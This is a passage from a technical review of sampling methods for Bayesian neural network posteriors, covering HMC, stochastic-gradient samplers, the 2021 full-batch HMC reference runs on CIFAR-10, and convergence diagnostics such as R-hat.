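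The leapfrog scheme is accurate because the slope of the surface changes gradually over one step. With ReLU units, the slope jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, and each jump adds to the energy error. This leads to more rejections, but the samples remain valid because the accept-reject step uses the true energy. Izmailov and colleagues replaced ReLU with Swish, a smooth function of similar shape, and found that acceptance improved without hurting the network's performance.

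They also computed every gradient from the full training set and switched off data augmentation, which usually means randomly cropping or flipping images during training. HMC needs a fixed energy surface because if the data change at random from one step to the next, the particle can't retrace its path and the argument for detailed balance fails. With random augmentation, the energy also no longer has a clean interpretation in terms of a likelihood.

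Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can use subsets of the data in its leapfrog steps. Neal describes a version that divides the data into fixed groups and uses one group per step, reshuffling their order for each trajectory. The samples remain valid because the reversed order is equally likely and the accept-reject step still uses the energy on all the data. He found that this version could save computation on neural networks with redundant data, but a larger energy error at the end of the trajectory reduced the savings.

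### Where stochastic-gradient samplers go wrong

The two main stochastic-gradient samplers are modifications of HMC. An HMC trajectory of one leapfrog step moves the weights by $-\tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\nabla U(w)+\varepsilon r$, which is a gradient step plus Gaussian noise. Physicists call this a Langevin equation. With $\eta=\varepsilon^2/2$, a gradient estimated from a small random batch and no accept-reject step, this becomes stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD):

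$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\widehat{\nabla U}(w)+\sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi,\qquad \widehat{\nabla U}(w)=-\nabla\ln p(w)-\frac NB\sum_{i\in\text{batch}}\nabla\ln p(y_i\mid x_i,w)$$

Here $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise, $N$ is the number of training examples and $B$ the number in the batch. Because the direction is new at every step, SGLD explores by a random walk. Stochastic-gradient HMC carries over part of the previous movement $v$:

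$$v\leftarrow(1-a)\,v-\eta\,\widehat{\nabla U}(w)+\sqrt{2a\eta}\;\xi,\qquad w\leftarrow w+v$$

The friction $a$ lies between 0 and 1, and $a=1$ gives SGLD again. With $a=0.1$, momentum persists for about ten steps, which suppresses the random walk.

Bias enters in two places, and the standard normal shows the size of each. Let the batch gradient equal the true gradient plus independent noise of variance $s^2$. If SGLD runs until its distribution settles, the variance of the weight is

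$$\frac{1+\varepsilon^2s^2/4}{1-\varepsilon^2/4}$$

where the correct answer is 1. The denominator comes from omitting the accept-reject step and the numerator from the batch noise.

| Long-run variance of the weight | $\varepsilon=0.5$ | $\varepsilon=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient, with accept-reject | 1 | 1 |
| Exact gradient, no accept-reject | 1.067 | 1.016 |
| Noisy gradient ($s^2=4$), no accept-reject | 1.333 | 1.079 |

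Halving $\varepsilon$ cuts the excess to about a quarter, but the random walk then needs four times as many steps to cover the same distance. The bias vanishes only as the step size, and with it the sampler's movement, goes to zero. Larger batches also reduce the bias, because $s^2$ is roughly proportional to $N^2/B$. In stochastic-gradient HMC, the noisy gradients add energy to the particle and friction removes it. The two balance correctly only if the injected noise is adjusted for the batch noise, whose size has to be estimated.

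Restoring the accept-reject step would remove the bias, but it requires computing the change in energy over the whole training set, which batches were meant to avoid. Izmailov and colleagues mention one exception, a method from 2020 that spreads the computation for the correction over many steps and is asymptotically exact.

They expected both sources of bias to make SGLD's distribution too spread out, and in the table they do. But in Yao and colleagues' small regression problem, SGLD's intervals were narrower than HMC's, probably because a slow chain also leaves parts of the posterior unvisited, which makes the uncertainty look smaller than it is. These two errors work in opposite directions, so scaling down SGLD's uncertainty can't correct it.

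### Other samplers that are nearly exact

Two other families of algorithms approach the exact posterior without relying on a single moving particle or small time steps. Sequential Monte Carlo draws many settings of the network's weights, called particles, from the prior and moves them towards the posterior. Each particle has an importance weight, which sets how much it contributes to averages. When a few particles dominate the averages, the algorithm resamples, copying particles with large importance weights and dropping those with small ones. The estimates become exact as the number of particles grows.

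In *Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks*, Millard, Murphy and colleagues (2026) moved the particles by leapfrog steps and replaced the accept-or-reject step with a change to each particle's importance weight. They multiplied the weight by $e^{H_{\text{old}}-H_{\text{new}}}$, the quantity HMC uses to decide on acceptance. They trained networks of 61,706 and 96,658 weights to classify small images. Trajectories of three leapfrog steps did better than single Langevin steps, with 98.0% accuracy against 93.1% on handwritten digits. Using all the data throughout took 10,659 seconds. A run that used a small batch for the first 90% of its iterations and all the data for the rest took 1,536 seconds and reached 97.8%. They measured test loss, accuracy and running time but not closeness to a reference posterior, so the experiments do not show that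 the runs' 200 iterations were enough to reach the posterior.

Piecewise deterministic Markov processes avoid time steps. In the ZigZag sampler, every weight moves up or down at constant speed and reverses direction at random times. The more steeply the energy rises in a weight's direction of travel, the more likely that weight is to reverse. The sampler has no integration error to correct, so it rejects no trajectories. Drawing the reversal times is difficult because it requires an upper bound on the reversal rate along the path ahead, and nobody has a formula for that bound in a neural network.

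*Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues, 2026) estimated the limit numerically over short stretches of path. The sampler is exact only if the estimate holds along the whole stretch, but the program checks it only at proposed reversal times. On a housing dataset, with networks of 752 and 5,852 parameters, the ZigZag sampler predicted about as well as the no-U-turn sampler. But for the same number of gradient evaluations, it produced about 20 times fewer effectively independent samples of the noise level on the smaller network and about 50 times fewer on the larger one. The Boomerang sampler, a related method that moves along curved paths around a Gaussian fitted at a trained network, did not converge on the larger network. Its 90% prediction intervals covered 82% of test outputs, compared with 89% for the no-U-turn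 sampler.

These processes can hold a weight at exactly zero for a while, so they can sample posteriors under priors that give zero a positive probability. HMC can't, because such priors have no density to differentiate at zero. On the housing data, with a prior that gave each weight a 10% chance of being non-zero, a ZigZag sampler that can do this set 86% to 89% of the weights to zero with a modest loss of accuracy. For larger networks trained on handwritten digits, Arnstad and colleagues used batches of 1,024 images, which made the sampler approximate, and they did not expect those runs to have converged.

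## What it takes to sample a modern network

In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues used a very large amount of computation to run full-batch HMC on image and text networks, producing the most widely used reference samples. Other researchers have since sampled much larger networks with roughly as much computation as training them takes, mainly by giving up some of the features that make HMC exact.

### The 2021 runs

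The main dataset was CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network was a ResNet-20, an image classifier with 20 layers and about 270,000 weights. Izmailov and colleagues split 40,960 of the 50,000 training images across 512 TPUv3 devices, Google's machine-learning chips, so each device handled 80 images. The gradient is a sum over images, so the devices can compute their shares in parallel and add them up. But the leapfrog steps have to run one after another, because each starts where the previous one ended.

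A ResNet-20 normally contains batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals by their mean and variance over the current batch of images. The prediction for one image therefore depends on the other images in the batch, so the likelihood is no longer a product of one term per image. Izmailov and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with filter response normalisation, which uses only the image being processed. They also left out data augmentation and replaced ReLU with Swish, for the reasons given in the previous section.

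The prior was a Gaussian with variance 1/5 for every weight, and the step size was 0.00001. The quarter-turn rule from the previous section then determines the number of leapfrog steps per sample:

$$L=\frac{\pi\alpha}{2\varepsilon}=\frac{\pi\sqrt{1/5}}{2\times0.00001}\approx70{,}248$$

Each step uses every training image once, so it takes as much computation as one epoch of ordinary training, which usually lasts at most a few hundred epochs. Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. At 70,248 steps per sample, they needed $3\times290\times70{,}248$, or about 61 million, epochs to keep 720 samples. One sample took about an hour, so all 870 would take 36 days if the chains ran one after another.

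The table below shows the proposal acceptance rates that Izmailov and colleagues measured at three step sizes. The last two columns follow from these rates and the quarter-turn rule.

| Step size | Average acceptance | Leapfrog steps per trajectory | Leapfrog steps per accepted proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 72% | 70,248 | 98,000 |
| 0.00005 | 46% | 14,050 | 31,000 |
| 0.0001 | 22% | 7,025 | 32,000 |

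By this count, the smallest step took about three times as much computation as the others, but it reduced the risk of missing the narrower parts of the posterior.

The text experiment classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, using a network that combines convolutional and recurrent layers. Its prior variance was 1/40, so the same rule and step size gave 24,836 leapfrog steps per sample. Izmailov and colleagues kept 400 samples from each of three chains. They also sampled networks with one hidden layer of 50 units on five small regression datasets, repeating the analysis on 20 random train-test splits.

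### Predictive performance and the choice of prior

On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, HMC classified 89.64% correctly, compared with 88.49% for a deep ensemble and 83.44% for a single network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method. HMC also had the best test log-likelihood of the three, although Izmailov and colleagues show this only in a plot. None of the three used data augmentation, which normally raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 considerably, so these results do not show that HMC beats a network trained in the usual way. The ranking also changes when the test images are corrupted, as a later section explains.

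A reference posterior depends on its prior, but in Izmailov and colleagues' experiments the choice of prior had only a small effect. Performance was fairly stable over a range of prior variances, and the network's architecture mattered more than the prior distribution of its weights. On the film reviews, accuracy varied by less than one percentage point among a Gaussian prior, a mixture of Gaussians, and a logistic prior, which produces large weights more often than the Gaussian.

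But this stability concerns test scores, which mostly reflect inputs similar to the training data. In the two-weight example, doubling the prior variance from 10 to 20 raises the variance of the output at $(1,1)$, where the measurement was made, only from 1.05 to 1.08. At $(1,-1)$, where the data give no information, the variance doubles from 20 to 40. Two priors can therefore give the same test score and very different uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs.

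### Sampling at about the cost of training

Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that sampling is now practical for networks of moderate size. In the studies they cite, sampling takes about as long as the training that precedes it, whereas it used to take 10 or 100 times as long. One reason is the warm start, which begins a chain at the weights of a trained network. Training quickly finds a region of high posterior probability, so the sampler doesn't have to search for one. Another reason is that researchers train several networks from different random starts and run a short chain from each in parallel. This takes less time than one long chain and covers regions that a single chain might never reach. Most of these samplers also use small batches and omit the accept-reject step.

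Paulin, Whalley and colleagues reduced the bias from small batches by changing the order in which the batches are used (*Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, 2024). Their sampler moves a particle with momentum, friction and random kicks, as in stochastic-gradient HMC. It goes through all the batches in a random order and then through the same batches in reverse, so that many of the errors cancel. For a posterior with a single well-behaved peak, they prove that the bias shrinks with the square of the step size. With independently drawn batches, it shrinks only in proportion to the step size.

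Paulin and colleagues used this method on a CIFAR-10 network with 73 million weights. They trained it for 22 epochs, averaged the weights over another 8, and sampled for 60 epochs starting from that average. They point out that its accuracy, 89.79%, is slightly higher than the 89.64% that HMC reached after 60 million epochs. But their network has about 270 times as many weights as the one sampled with HMC, so the similar accuracy is no evidence that the 90-epoch run came as close to its own posterior as HMC did.

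Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, used a particle that moves at constant speed while the gradient changes only its direction. In the full-batch version, random changes of direction help the particle explore, and they do not distort its long-run distribution as long as the noise is equally strong in every direction. The noise from small batches could replace these random changes without extra computation, but it is usually much stronger in some directions than in others. Sommer and colleagues prove that such uneven noise biases the samples even when the time steps are infinitely small. Their sampler, pSMILE, keeps a running estimate of the noise in each weight's gradient and rescales the weights to even it out.

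They ran eight chains on a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights. Each chain took 15,000 steps with batches of 512 images, which is about 150 epochs, and contributed 100 samples. They also ran four chains on a vision transformer with 22 million weights, using Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. The table compares these results, and those of Paulin and colleagues, with trained networks. Higher log-likelihoods are better.

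| Network and data | Method | Accuracy | Test log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | 89.95% | −0.303 |
| | pSMILE | 91.35% | −0.260 |
| Vision transformer, Imagenette | Deep ensemble | 76.88% | −0.986 |
| | pSMILE | 77.32% | −0.771 |
| 73-million-weight network, CIFAR-10 | Single network with averaged weights | 89.43% | −0.562 |
| | Paulin and colleagues' sampler | 89.79% | −0.309 |

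In each case, sampling improved the log-likelihood much more than the accuracy. The largest network had the weakest baseline, a single trained network instead of an ensemble. On the ResNet-18, an older sampler that repeatedly raises and lowers its step size did as well as pSMILE, with an accuracy of 91.40% and a log-likelihood of −0.258.

On a small regression dataset, Sommer and Rügamer found that one chain of 1,000 samples had a similar log-likelihood to a deep ensemble of 35 networks and took less time to run. For large language models, researchers have so far sampled only part of the weights. Sommer and Rügamer cite an experiment that sampled 218 million of the 8 billion weights in Meta's Llama 3. Sampling detected unfamiliar text better than ordinary fine-tuning did, scoring 0.95 against 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but its loss on English text was slightly worse,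 at 4.40 against 4.20.

Much of the remaining computation happens at prediction time, because every stored sample is a complete network that must process each new input. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that predictions from a sampled network can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as those from a single network, and call for methods that compress many samples into a few.

### Why these samplers omit the accept-reject step

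Samples from a finite run have three kinds of error. Initialisation error arises when the chain hasn't moved far enough from its starting point, and Monte Carlo error arises because the number of samples is limited. Discretisation error comes from simulating continuous motion in steps, and the accept-reject step removes it. Sommer and Rügamer argue that the first two errors are usually much larger than the discretisation error if the step size is small enough. In a network with millions of weights, using an accept-reject step often leads to very low acceptance rates. A fixed compute budget then yields few distinct samples, so removing the discretisation error this way increases the larger Monte Carlo error.

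The standard normal example from the previous section shows when this holds. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.25, omitting the accept-reject step makes the variance 1.6% too large. The typical random error in a variance estimate from $n$ independent samples is $\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 14% for 100 samples. It falls to 1.6% only after about 8,000 samples, more than most network experiments collect. Batch noise weakens the argument because it raised the bias in the same example to 7.9%, which equals the random error at only about 320 samples.

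Paulin and colleagues used logistic regression, a model with no hidden layers, to classify a real dataset of small clothing pictures. A sampler with an accept-reject step accepted 84% of its proposals, but only with a step size of $10^{-5}$. Their own sampler had essentially the same calibration and accuracy with a step size 100 times larger. However, this posterior has a single peak, so the comparison provides little evidence about discretisation error in a network.

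Batch noise can cause much larger errors than time steps do. Sommer and colleagues tested their sampler, pSMILE, on a ten-dimensional Gaussian with a known answer, adding strong noise that was uneven and correlated between directions. The bias they report implies a typical error in a variance of about 33% for pSMILE, about 61% for stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, and about 1% for the full-batch version of their method without the added noise. The noise was deliberately severe, so these figures are not estimates of the error on real networks. But they show that evening out the noise reduces the bias without removing it, as Sommer and colleagues acknowledge. The related method in *Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches* (2026) treats the batch noise as Gaussian and estimates its variance for each component of the gradient.

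The step size must also be small enough. In place of an accept-reject step, pSMILE has a safeguard that cancels any step whose energy error is among the largest 2% expected from recent steps. When Sommer and colleagues removed this safeguard from a version of the sampler without noise rescaling, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91% to 10%, the level of random guessing. But the safeguard doesn't satisfy detailed balance, so it can't guarantee that the chain converges to the posterior.

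### Whether such samples can serve as a reference

The predictions of pSMILE depend on its step size, which they should not do if the sampler has converged to the posterior. On the vision transformer, the log-likelihood was −1.059 with an initial step size of 0.20, −0.771 with 0.15, −0.893 with 0.10 and −0.938 with 0.05. As the step shrinks from 0.15, the score approaches the deep ensemble's −0.986, as one would expect if the chains hardly left their starting points. This supports Sommer and Rügamer's view that initialisation error dominates when steps are small. The best score in the table therefore depends on the sampler's tuning and can't be taken as a property of the posterior.

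Paulin and colleagues sample from a modified posterior, with an added penalty that pulls the weights towards the trained network, because the posterior is easier to sample near a trained solution. In the 73-million-weight experiment, the prior had a precision (one over the variance) of 1 and the penalty had a precision of 50. A weight that the data do not constrain would have a variance of 1 under the true posterior, but $1/(1+50)\approx0.02$ under the modified one. If such weights affect predictions on unfamiliar inputs, the sampler will underestimate the uncertainty there, however long it runs. Paulin and colleagues acknowledge that this local distribution can be far from the full posterior. They recommend combining chains from several trained networks, although each result for the largest network came from a single chain. But if each chain stays near its starting point, the combined samples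 will not represent the regions in proportion to their posterior probability, a flaw that Neal noted in pooled runs. Paulin and colleagues also kept batch normalisation, so the likelihood of one image depends on the others in its batch.

Sommer and Rügamer accept that nobody can guarantee convergence on large networks with a realistic amount of computation, and they describe sampling as an approximate method. They claim it approximates the posterior better than methods that assume a particular shape for it, such as a Gaussian. Their evidence for large networks consists mostly of predictive scores. These scores are good reasons to use sampling for prediction, but Sommer and colleagues warn that a high log-likelihood does not imply a faithful approximation of the posterior.

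Full-batch samplers are more credible references, but researchers often still compare scores instead of predictions. For regression networks with about 700 weights, Sommer and colleagues use a full-batch ensemble of chains as their gold standard, although it also omits the accept-reject step. With the same number of passes through the data, the small-batch version almost matched the ensemble's log-likelihood on two datasets (0.633 against 0.665, and 0.221 against 0.226). On the third, it scored 2.018 against 2.204, a gap several times larger than the variation between data splits.

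For now, it is better to treat the new samplers as approximations to test than as replacements for the 2021 reference. Izmailov and colleagues published their HMC samples, so one could run a new sampler on the same ResNet-20, with the same prior and images, and measure its agreement and total variation against those samples. Neither Paulin and colleagues nor Sommer and colleagues report such a comparison.

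## Whether the sampler has covered the posterior

A finite HMC run may miss part of the posterior, so researchers usually run several chains from different starting points and compare them. If the chains' estimates clearly differ, at least one is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that the chains have covered the posterior, because they may all have missed the same part of it.

### R-hat

R-hat expresses this comparison as a number for a single quantity, such as one weight or the probability of one class for one image. Take $M$ chains of $N$ samples each. Let $\bar\theta_m$ be the quantity's mean in chain $m$, $s_m^2$ its variance there, and $\bar\theta$ its mean over all chains. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, give the standard formula:

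$$W=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}s_m^2,\qquad \frac BN=\frac1{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\bar\theta_m-\bar\theta)^2,\qquad \hat R=\sqrt{\frac{\frac{N-1}{N}W+\frac BN}{W}}$$

The numerator estimates the quantity's total variance, including the differences between chains, and the denominator is the average variance within a chain. If all chains sample the same distribution, R-hat approaches 1 as they get longer.

Suppose two long chains have means 0 and 1, and each has variance 1. The overall mean is 0.5, so $B/N=0.25+0.25=0.5$ and R-hat is $\sqrt{1.5}\approx1.22$. If each chain has variance 9 instead, the same gap between the means gives an R-hat of only $\sqrt{9.5/9}\approx1.03$. R-hat therefore measures the gap between the chain means relative to the spread within the chains.

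For many years, researchers accepted an R-hat below 1.1 as good enough. Vehtari and colleagues found that R-hat can fall below 1.1 well before a chain converges, and they recommend running at least four chains and using a threshold of 1.01. They also split each chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains, which helps detect a chain that is still drifting.

Thresholds can be compared directly only if they use the same formula. Izmailov and colleagues used a version without the square root and with a correction for the number of chains, like TensorFlow's *tfp.mcmc.potential_scale_reduction*. Their formula gives 1.75 and 1.08 for the two examples. With their three chains, a threshold of 1.1 in their formula corresponds to about 1.04 in the formula above, which is stricter than 1.1 but looser than 1.01.

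R-hat compares only the chains' means. In one of Vehtari and colleagues' tests, one of four chains had a third of the variance of the others, yet R-hat stayed well under 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions. Their improved version, which replaces the samples by their ranks and also compares the chains' spreads, detected the problem. *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (Moins, Arbel and colleagues, 2022) computes R-hat separately for different parts of the distribution. For example, two long chains with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 3 have an ordinary R-hat of 1. But 2.3% of the first chain's samples lie below −2, compared with 25.2% of the second's, and R-hat for whether a sample lies below −2 is 1.12. Moins and colleagues still call diagnosing convergence "an essentially unsolved problem".

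For classification, the posterior predictive distribution is the mean of the sampled networks' class probabilities, so comparing means is the right check for it. Dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts also depends on how much those probabilities vary from network to network, which the ordinary R-hat does not check.

### How well the 2021 chains agreed

Izmailov and colleagues computed R-hat for the probability of every class on every test input. About 91% of the values for CIFAR-10 and 98% of those for the IMDB film reviews were below 1.1. They also computed R-hat for every weight. Most of these values were small, but some were so large that the chains were clearly sampling different distributions over the weights.

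Two chains can pass this test and still predict different classes. Suppose the probability that a film review is positive averages 0.45 in one chain and 0.55 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each. The first chain then predicts a negative review and the second a positive one. The gap between the averages is a third of the standard deviation, as in the second example above, so R-hat is again 1.03, or 1.08 on the 2021 scale, and both chains pass.

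Izmailov and colleagues compared the predictions of one HMC chain with the average predictions of the other two, which served as the reference. The two predicted the same class on 94.0% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, and the total variation between their predicted class probabilities was 0.074. On images corrupted by noise, blur and similar damage, agreement fell to 86.0% and total variation rose to 0.133.

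These figures limit how finely the reference can rank other methods. On ordinary images, a small difference between two methods that both agree with HMC near 94% of the time means little. If the three chains have independent and equally large errors, the error of their average is about 0.47 times the distance between one chain and the other two combined. The pooled reference would then be roughly 0.035 in total variation from the exact answer on ordinary images, and 0.063 on corrupted ones. An error of 0.035 could move the reference that much closer to one method and that much further from another, so only a gap of more than 0.07 between their scores would guarantee their order. Smaller gaps can still be informative, because an error in the reference often affects both scores similarly. But if all three chains have missed the same region, the reference could be much further from the exact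 answer, and comparing the chains would not reveal it.

Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, reanalysed the published samples and were more critical. The three chains, taken separately, all had the same most likely class for 90% of images in the ordinary test set, but for less than 60% under some kinds of corruption. This count is stricter than the 2021 measure, which averages two of the chains first and so can miss cases where one chain differs from the other two.

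To measure how much disagreement could come from having few samples, Sharma and colleagues made artificial chains by resampling the first chain with replacement. These chains agreed on more than 94% of images in each of the datasets examined. They had the same near ties between classes, so ties alone can't explain the drop below 60%. Resampling treats the samples as independent, so it understates the noise if successive samples are correlated, but strong correlation would mean that the chains were too short.

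Sharma and colleagues conclude that none of the chains explored the whole posterior predictive distribution well, and that more chains would probably find new parts of it. Izmailov and colleagues say in their abstract that one long chain can represent the posterior about as well as several shorter ones. The evidence for this claim is stronger for ordinary images than for corrupted ones, where a reference is most useful because the networks are less certain.

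### Why the weights are hard to check

The large R-hat values for some weights are weaker evidence of failure than they seem, because many weight settings are equivalent. Swapping two hidden units changes neither the function nor the posterior density, since the usual Gaussian prior treats all units in a layer alike. With tanh units, whose output changes sign when their input does, reversing the sign of all the weights into and out of a unit also leaves both unchanged. A layer of 50 such units therefore has $50!\times2^{50}$, or about $3\times10^{79}$, equally probable copies of each setting.

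Rescaling a ReLU unit, by contrast, changes the prior density. Under a standard Gaussian prior, changing a unit's incoming and outgoing weights from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5) reduces the density to about a third.

Two chains can explore the same functions but with two hidden units swapped. A given weight might then average 2 in one chain and −2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each. Its R-hat would be 5.7, although the chains' predictions are identical. Matthew Hoffman, a co-author of the 2021 study, pointed out in *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, a discussion on the forum of the statistics software Stan, that randomly permuting the hidden units during a run could also make R-hat misleadingly low. This is a valid sampling move because it leaves the posterior unchanged. In the example, it would give the weight the same mixture of values around 2 and −2 in both chains, and R-hat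 would fall to about 1 without either chain finding a new function.

Convergence diagnostics also give reassuring values for weights that the data barely constrain. In the linear network of Kobialka and colleagues, each weight keeps almost all of its prior variance, so chains can agree on every weight without having explored the combinations of weights that determine the function.

Hoffman pictures the posterior of a large network as a thin shell of marble with fine veins. The shell comes from the prior: with 270,000 weights of variance 1/5, almost every prior draw lies at a distance of 231 to 233 from the origin. The veins are the parts of the shell where the network fits the training data. If they are fine and evenly spread, each weight's marginal distribution will be close to its prior. Hoffman recalls that this was roughly true of the middle layers, but that weights near the input and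 output took extreme values more often.

Permutations do not explain all the differences between the chains. Hoffman noted that if permutations were the only obstacle, the chains would have different weights but make the same predictions. The chains' predictions mostly matched, but not always. Hoffman was not sure that anyone had obtained an unbiased sample from the posterior of a finite network, but considered HMC much less hopeless than it had seemed a few years earlier.

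Checking predictions avoids the symmetries, and predictions are what users need, but the result depends on which inputs one checks. In the two-weight example, suppose $w_1-w_2$ stays near $-4$ in one chain and near $+4$ in another, with a standard deviation of 2 within each, while both chains explore the sum $w_1+w_2$ properly. R-hat is then 1 at the input $(1,1)$, where the output is the sum, but 3 at $(1,-1)$, where the output is the difference. A test set containing only inputs like $(1,1)$ would not reveal that both chains are stuck.

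Sommer and Rügamer therefore regard weight-space diagnostics as uninformative for networks in which different weights can produce the same function, and they warn that function-space diagnostics can encourage misleading uniformity. They think the field still lacks a suitable way to assess convergence. Running many chains in parallel, as they recommend, makes finding a missed region more likely, but it helps less if all the chains start from networks trained in the same way.

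### The objection from volume

About four years after the 2021 study, Lucius Bushnaq argued that its chains probably did not sample the posterior correctly (*This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*). A network's architecture maps exponentially more weight settings to simple functions than to complex ones, so simple functions should have more of the posterior probability. Bushnaq attributes networks' ability to generalise to this difference. The chains might jump rapidly between basins (regions of low loss) and spend too little time in the large ones. Agreement in function space would not rule this out, so Bushnaq thinks chains must mix in weight space.

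Volume can matter as much as Bushnaq says. With two weights, each between −1 and 1, the loss $w_1^2$ forms a valley and the loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$ forms a bowl. Both have a minimum loss of zero, but the area with a loss below 0.0001 is 0.04 for the valley and about 0.0003 for the bowl. If both shapes occurred in one posterior with a flat prior and enough data to confine the weights to such low losses, the valley would hold over 100 times as much probability, and a sampler that found both minima but sampled them equally often would be badly wrong.

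On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, the HMC samples reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for networks trained by SGD. On corrupted images, Izmailov and colleagues report almost equal accuracy, 70.9% for HMC and 71.0% for SGD, although HMC falls behind when the corruption is severe. Part of Bushnaq's evidence is that the HMC samples generalised worse than the SGD networks, but this holds only under a shift in the inputs.

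Even there, poor predictions would not prove that the sampling was poor. Exact Bayesian updating is guaranteed to be the best method only on average over problems drawn from the prior, as in the Neural Testbed, although Bushnaq argues that it cannot do worse than SGD. A Gaussian prior on the weights of an image network is a convenient choice, and nobody has shown that it describes corrupted photographs well.

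The suggested mechanism also conflicts with detailed balance. Suppose a broad basin holds 90% of the posterior and a narrow one 10%. In the long run, a valid chain crosses equally often in each direction. If it leaves the narrow basin in 9% of the iterations it spends there, it must leave the broad one in 1% of the iterations it spends there, because $0.1\times0.09=0.9\times0.01$. It therefore spends nine times as long in the broad basin, and frequent jumps help it reach the right proportions sooner. The danger is that jumps are too rare, as in the earlier example of two valleys separated by a high ridge. Too large a step size can also cause errors, but it tends to keep a chain out of narrow regions, the opposite of what Bushnaq suspects.

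A chain also does not have to visit every part of weight space. The probability of each function is the total over all the weight settings that compute it. Reordering the hidden units does not change the function, so a chain can keep to one ordering without loss. It must still explore the volume of weights that compute each function in order to sample different functions in the right proportions.

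However, Bushnaq is right that agreement in function space does not prove that the chains have sampled these proportions correctly. Suppose 10% of the posterior lies in an isolated region with different predictions, and each chain has a 10% chance of starting there and never crosses into or out of the region. The probability that all three chains miss the region is $0.9^3$, or 73%, and a fourth chain would reduce it only to 66%. Chains that all missed the region would agree with one another, and R-hat would be close to 1 for every prediction.

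### Samplers tested against known answers

Comparing chains with one another cannot reveal an error they all share, so researchers also test samplers on posteriors they already know by other means. *posteriordb*, a public collection of posteriors for testing algorithms, provides reference draws for some of its problems. As a reference, Magnusson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prefer expectations known from a formula, then independent draws from the posterior, and use MCMC only as a last resort.

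HMC fails on Neal's funnel in any realistic run. In a typical version, $v$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and $x$ given $v$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $e^{v/2}$. The standard deviation of $x$ is therefore about 0.05 when $v=-6$ and about 20 when $v=6$, and no single step size suits both the narrow and the wide region. One can sample the funnel exactly by drawing $v$ and a standard Gaussian $z$ and setting $x=e^{v/2}z$, but nobody knows a change of variables that makes exact sampling this easy for neural network posteriors.

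When Magnusson and colleagues have to use MCMC for reference draws, they require at least 10,000 draws, an R-hat below 1.01 for every parameter, and a correlation between successive draws below 0.05 in absolute value. If the sampler is HMC, they also require that no trajectory diverges, because a divergence is a sign that the simulation has become inaccurate. With 10,000 independent draws, the typical error in an estimated mean is 1% of the posterior standard deviation.

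The 2021 CIFAR-10 samples do not meet this standard. There are only 720 of them, so the error would be at least 3.7% even if they were independent, and many R-hat values are too high. High values for individual weights are less serious, since permutations alone can cause them, but some of the high values are for predictions. Of the 147 posteriors in the collection, 46 have reference draws. Magnusson and colleagues list Bayesian neural networks among the posteriors for which such draws may be impossible or impractical to compute.

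Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, found a way to test samplers on networks with up to 100 million weights by using deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in a row. These networks compute only linear functions, but many combinations of matrices have the same product, so the low-loss regions have complicated shapes. Near a minimum $w_0$, the volume of weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to $\epsilon^{\lambda}$. The exponent $\lambda$, called the local learning coefficient, is 1/2 for the valley above and 1 for the bowl. Recent mathematical results give its exact value for deep linear networks, while for most other networks it is too hard to compute exactly.

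A sampler that explores the region correctly should recover this exponent from the losses it visits:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)]-L_n(w_0)\Big)$$

Here $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples, the expectation is over the sampled weights, and $\beta$ is the exponent on the likelihood. Hitchcock and Hoogland started each run at a known minimum and kept it nearby with a Gaussian penalty. They tested five stochastic-gradient samplers, including SGLD, stochastic-gradient HMC and two versions of SGLD that adapt the step size for each weight.

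Every sampler seemed able to give the right exponent on average at some step size, but the two adaptive versions did so over a wider range. With plain SGLD, a substantial share of runs broke down numerically at the step sizes that gave the right average. SGLD also underestimated the exponent at the most degenerate minima, where the weights can change most freely without changing the loss, but was accurate at more typical ones. The adaptive versions overestimated it at the typical minima.

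Nobody knows the right exponent for a real network, so it matters whether we can tell when a sampler is badly tuned. Hitchcock and Hoogland also ran samplers on a small language model. When the step size was too large, one of the adaptive versions failed visibly, while SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates.

They also explain why the standard convergence proofs do not cover these samplers. The proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, but in a linear network with more than one layer, it grows faster than the weights do. For example, with the loss $w^4$, whose gradient is $4w^3$, and a step size of 0.01, a run that starts at $w = 10$ moves to −30 and then to 1,050, ignoring the added noise. An accept-reject step would reject such moves.

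The benchmark did not include full-batch HMC, and it tests only how well a sampler explores around one minimum. A sampler could pass it and still sample separate regions of the posterior in the wrong proportions, which is the main doubt about the 2021 chains.

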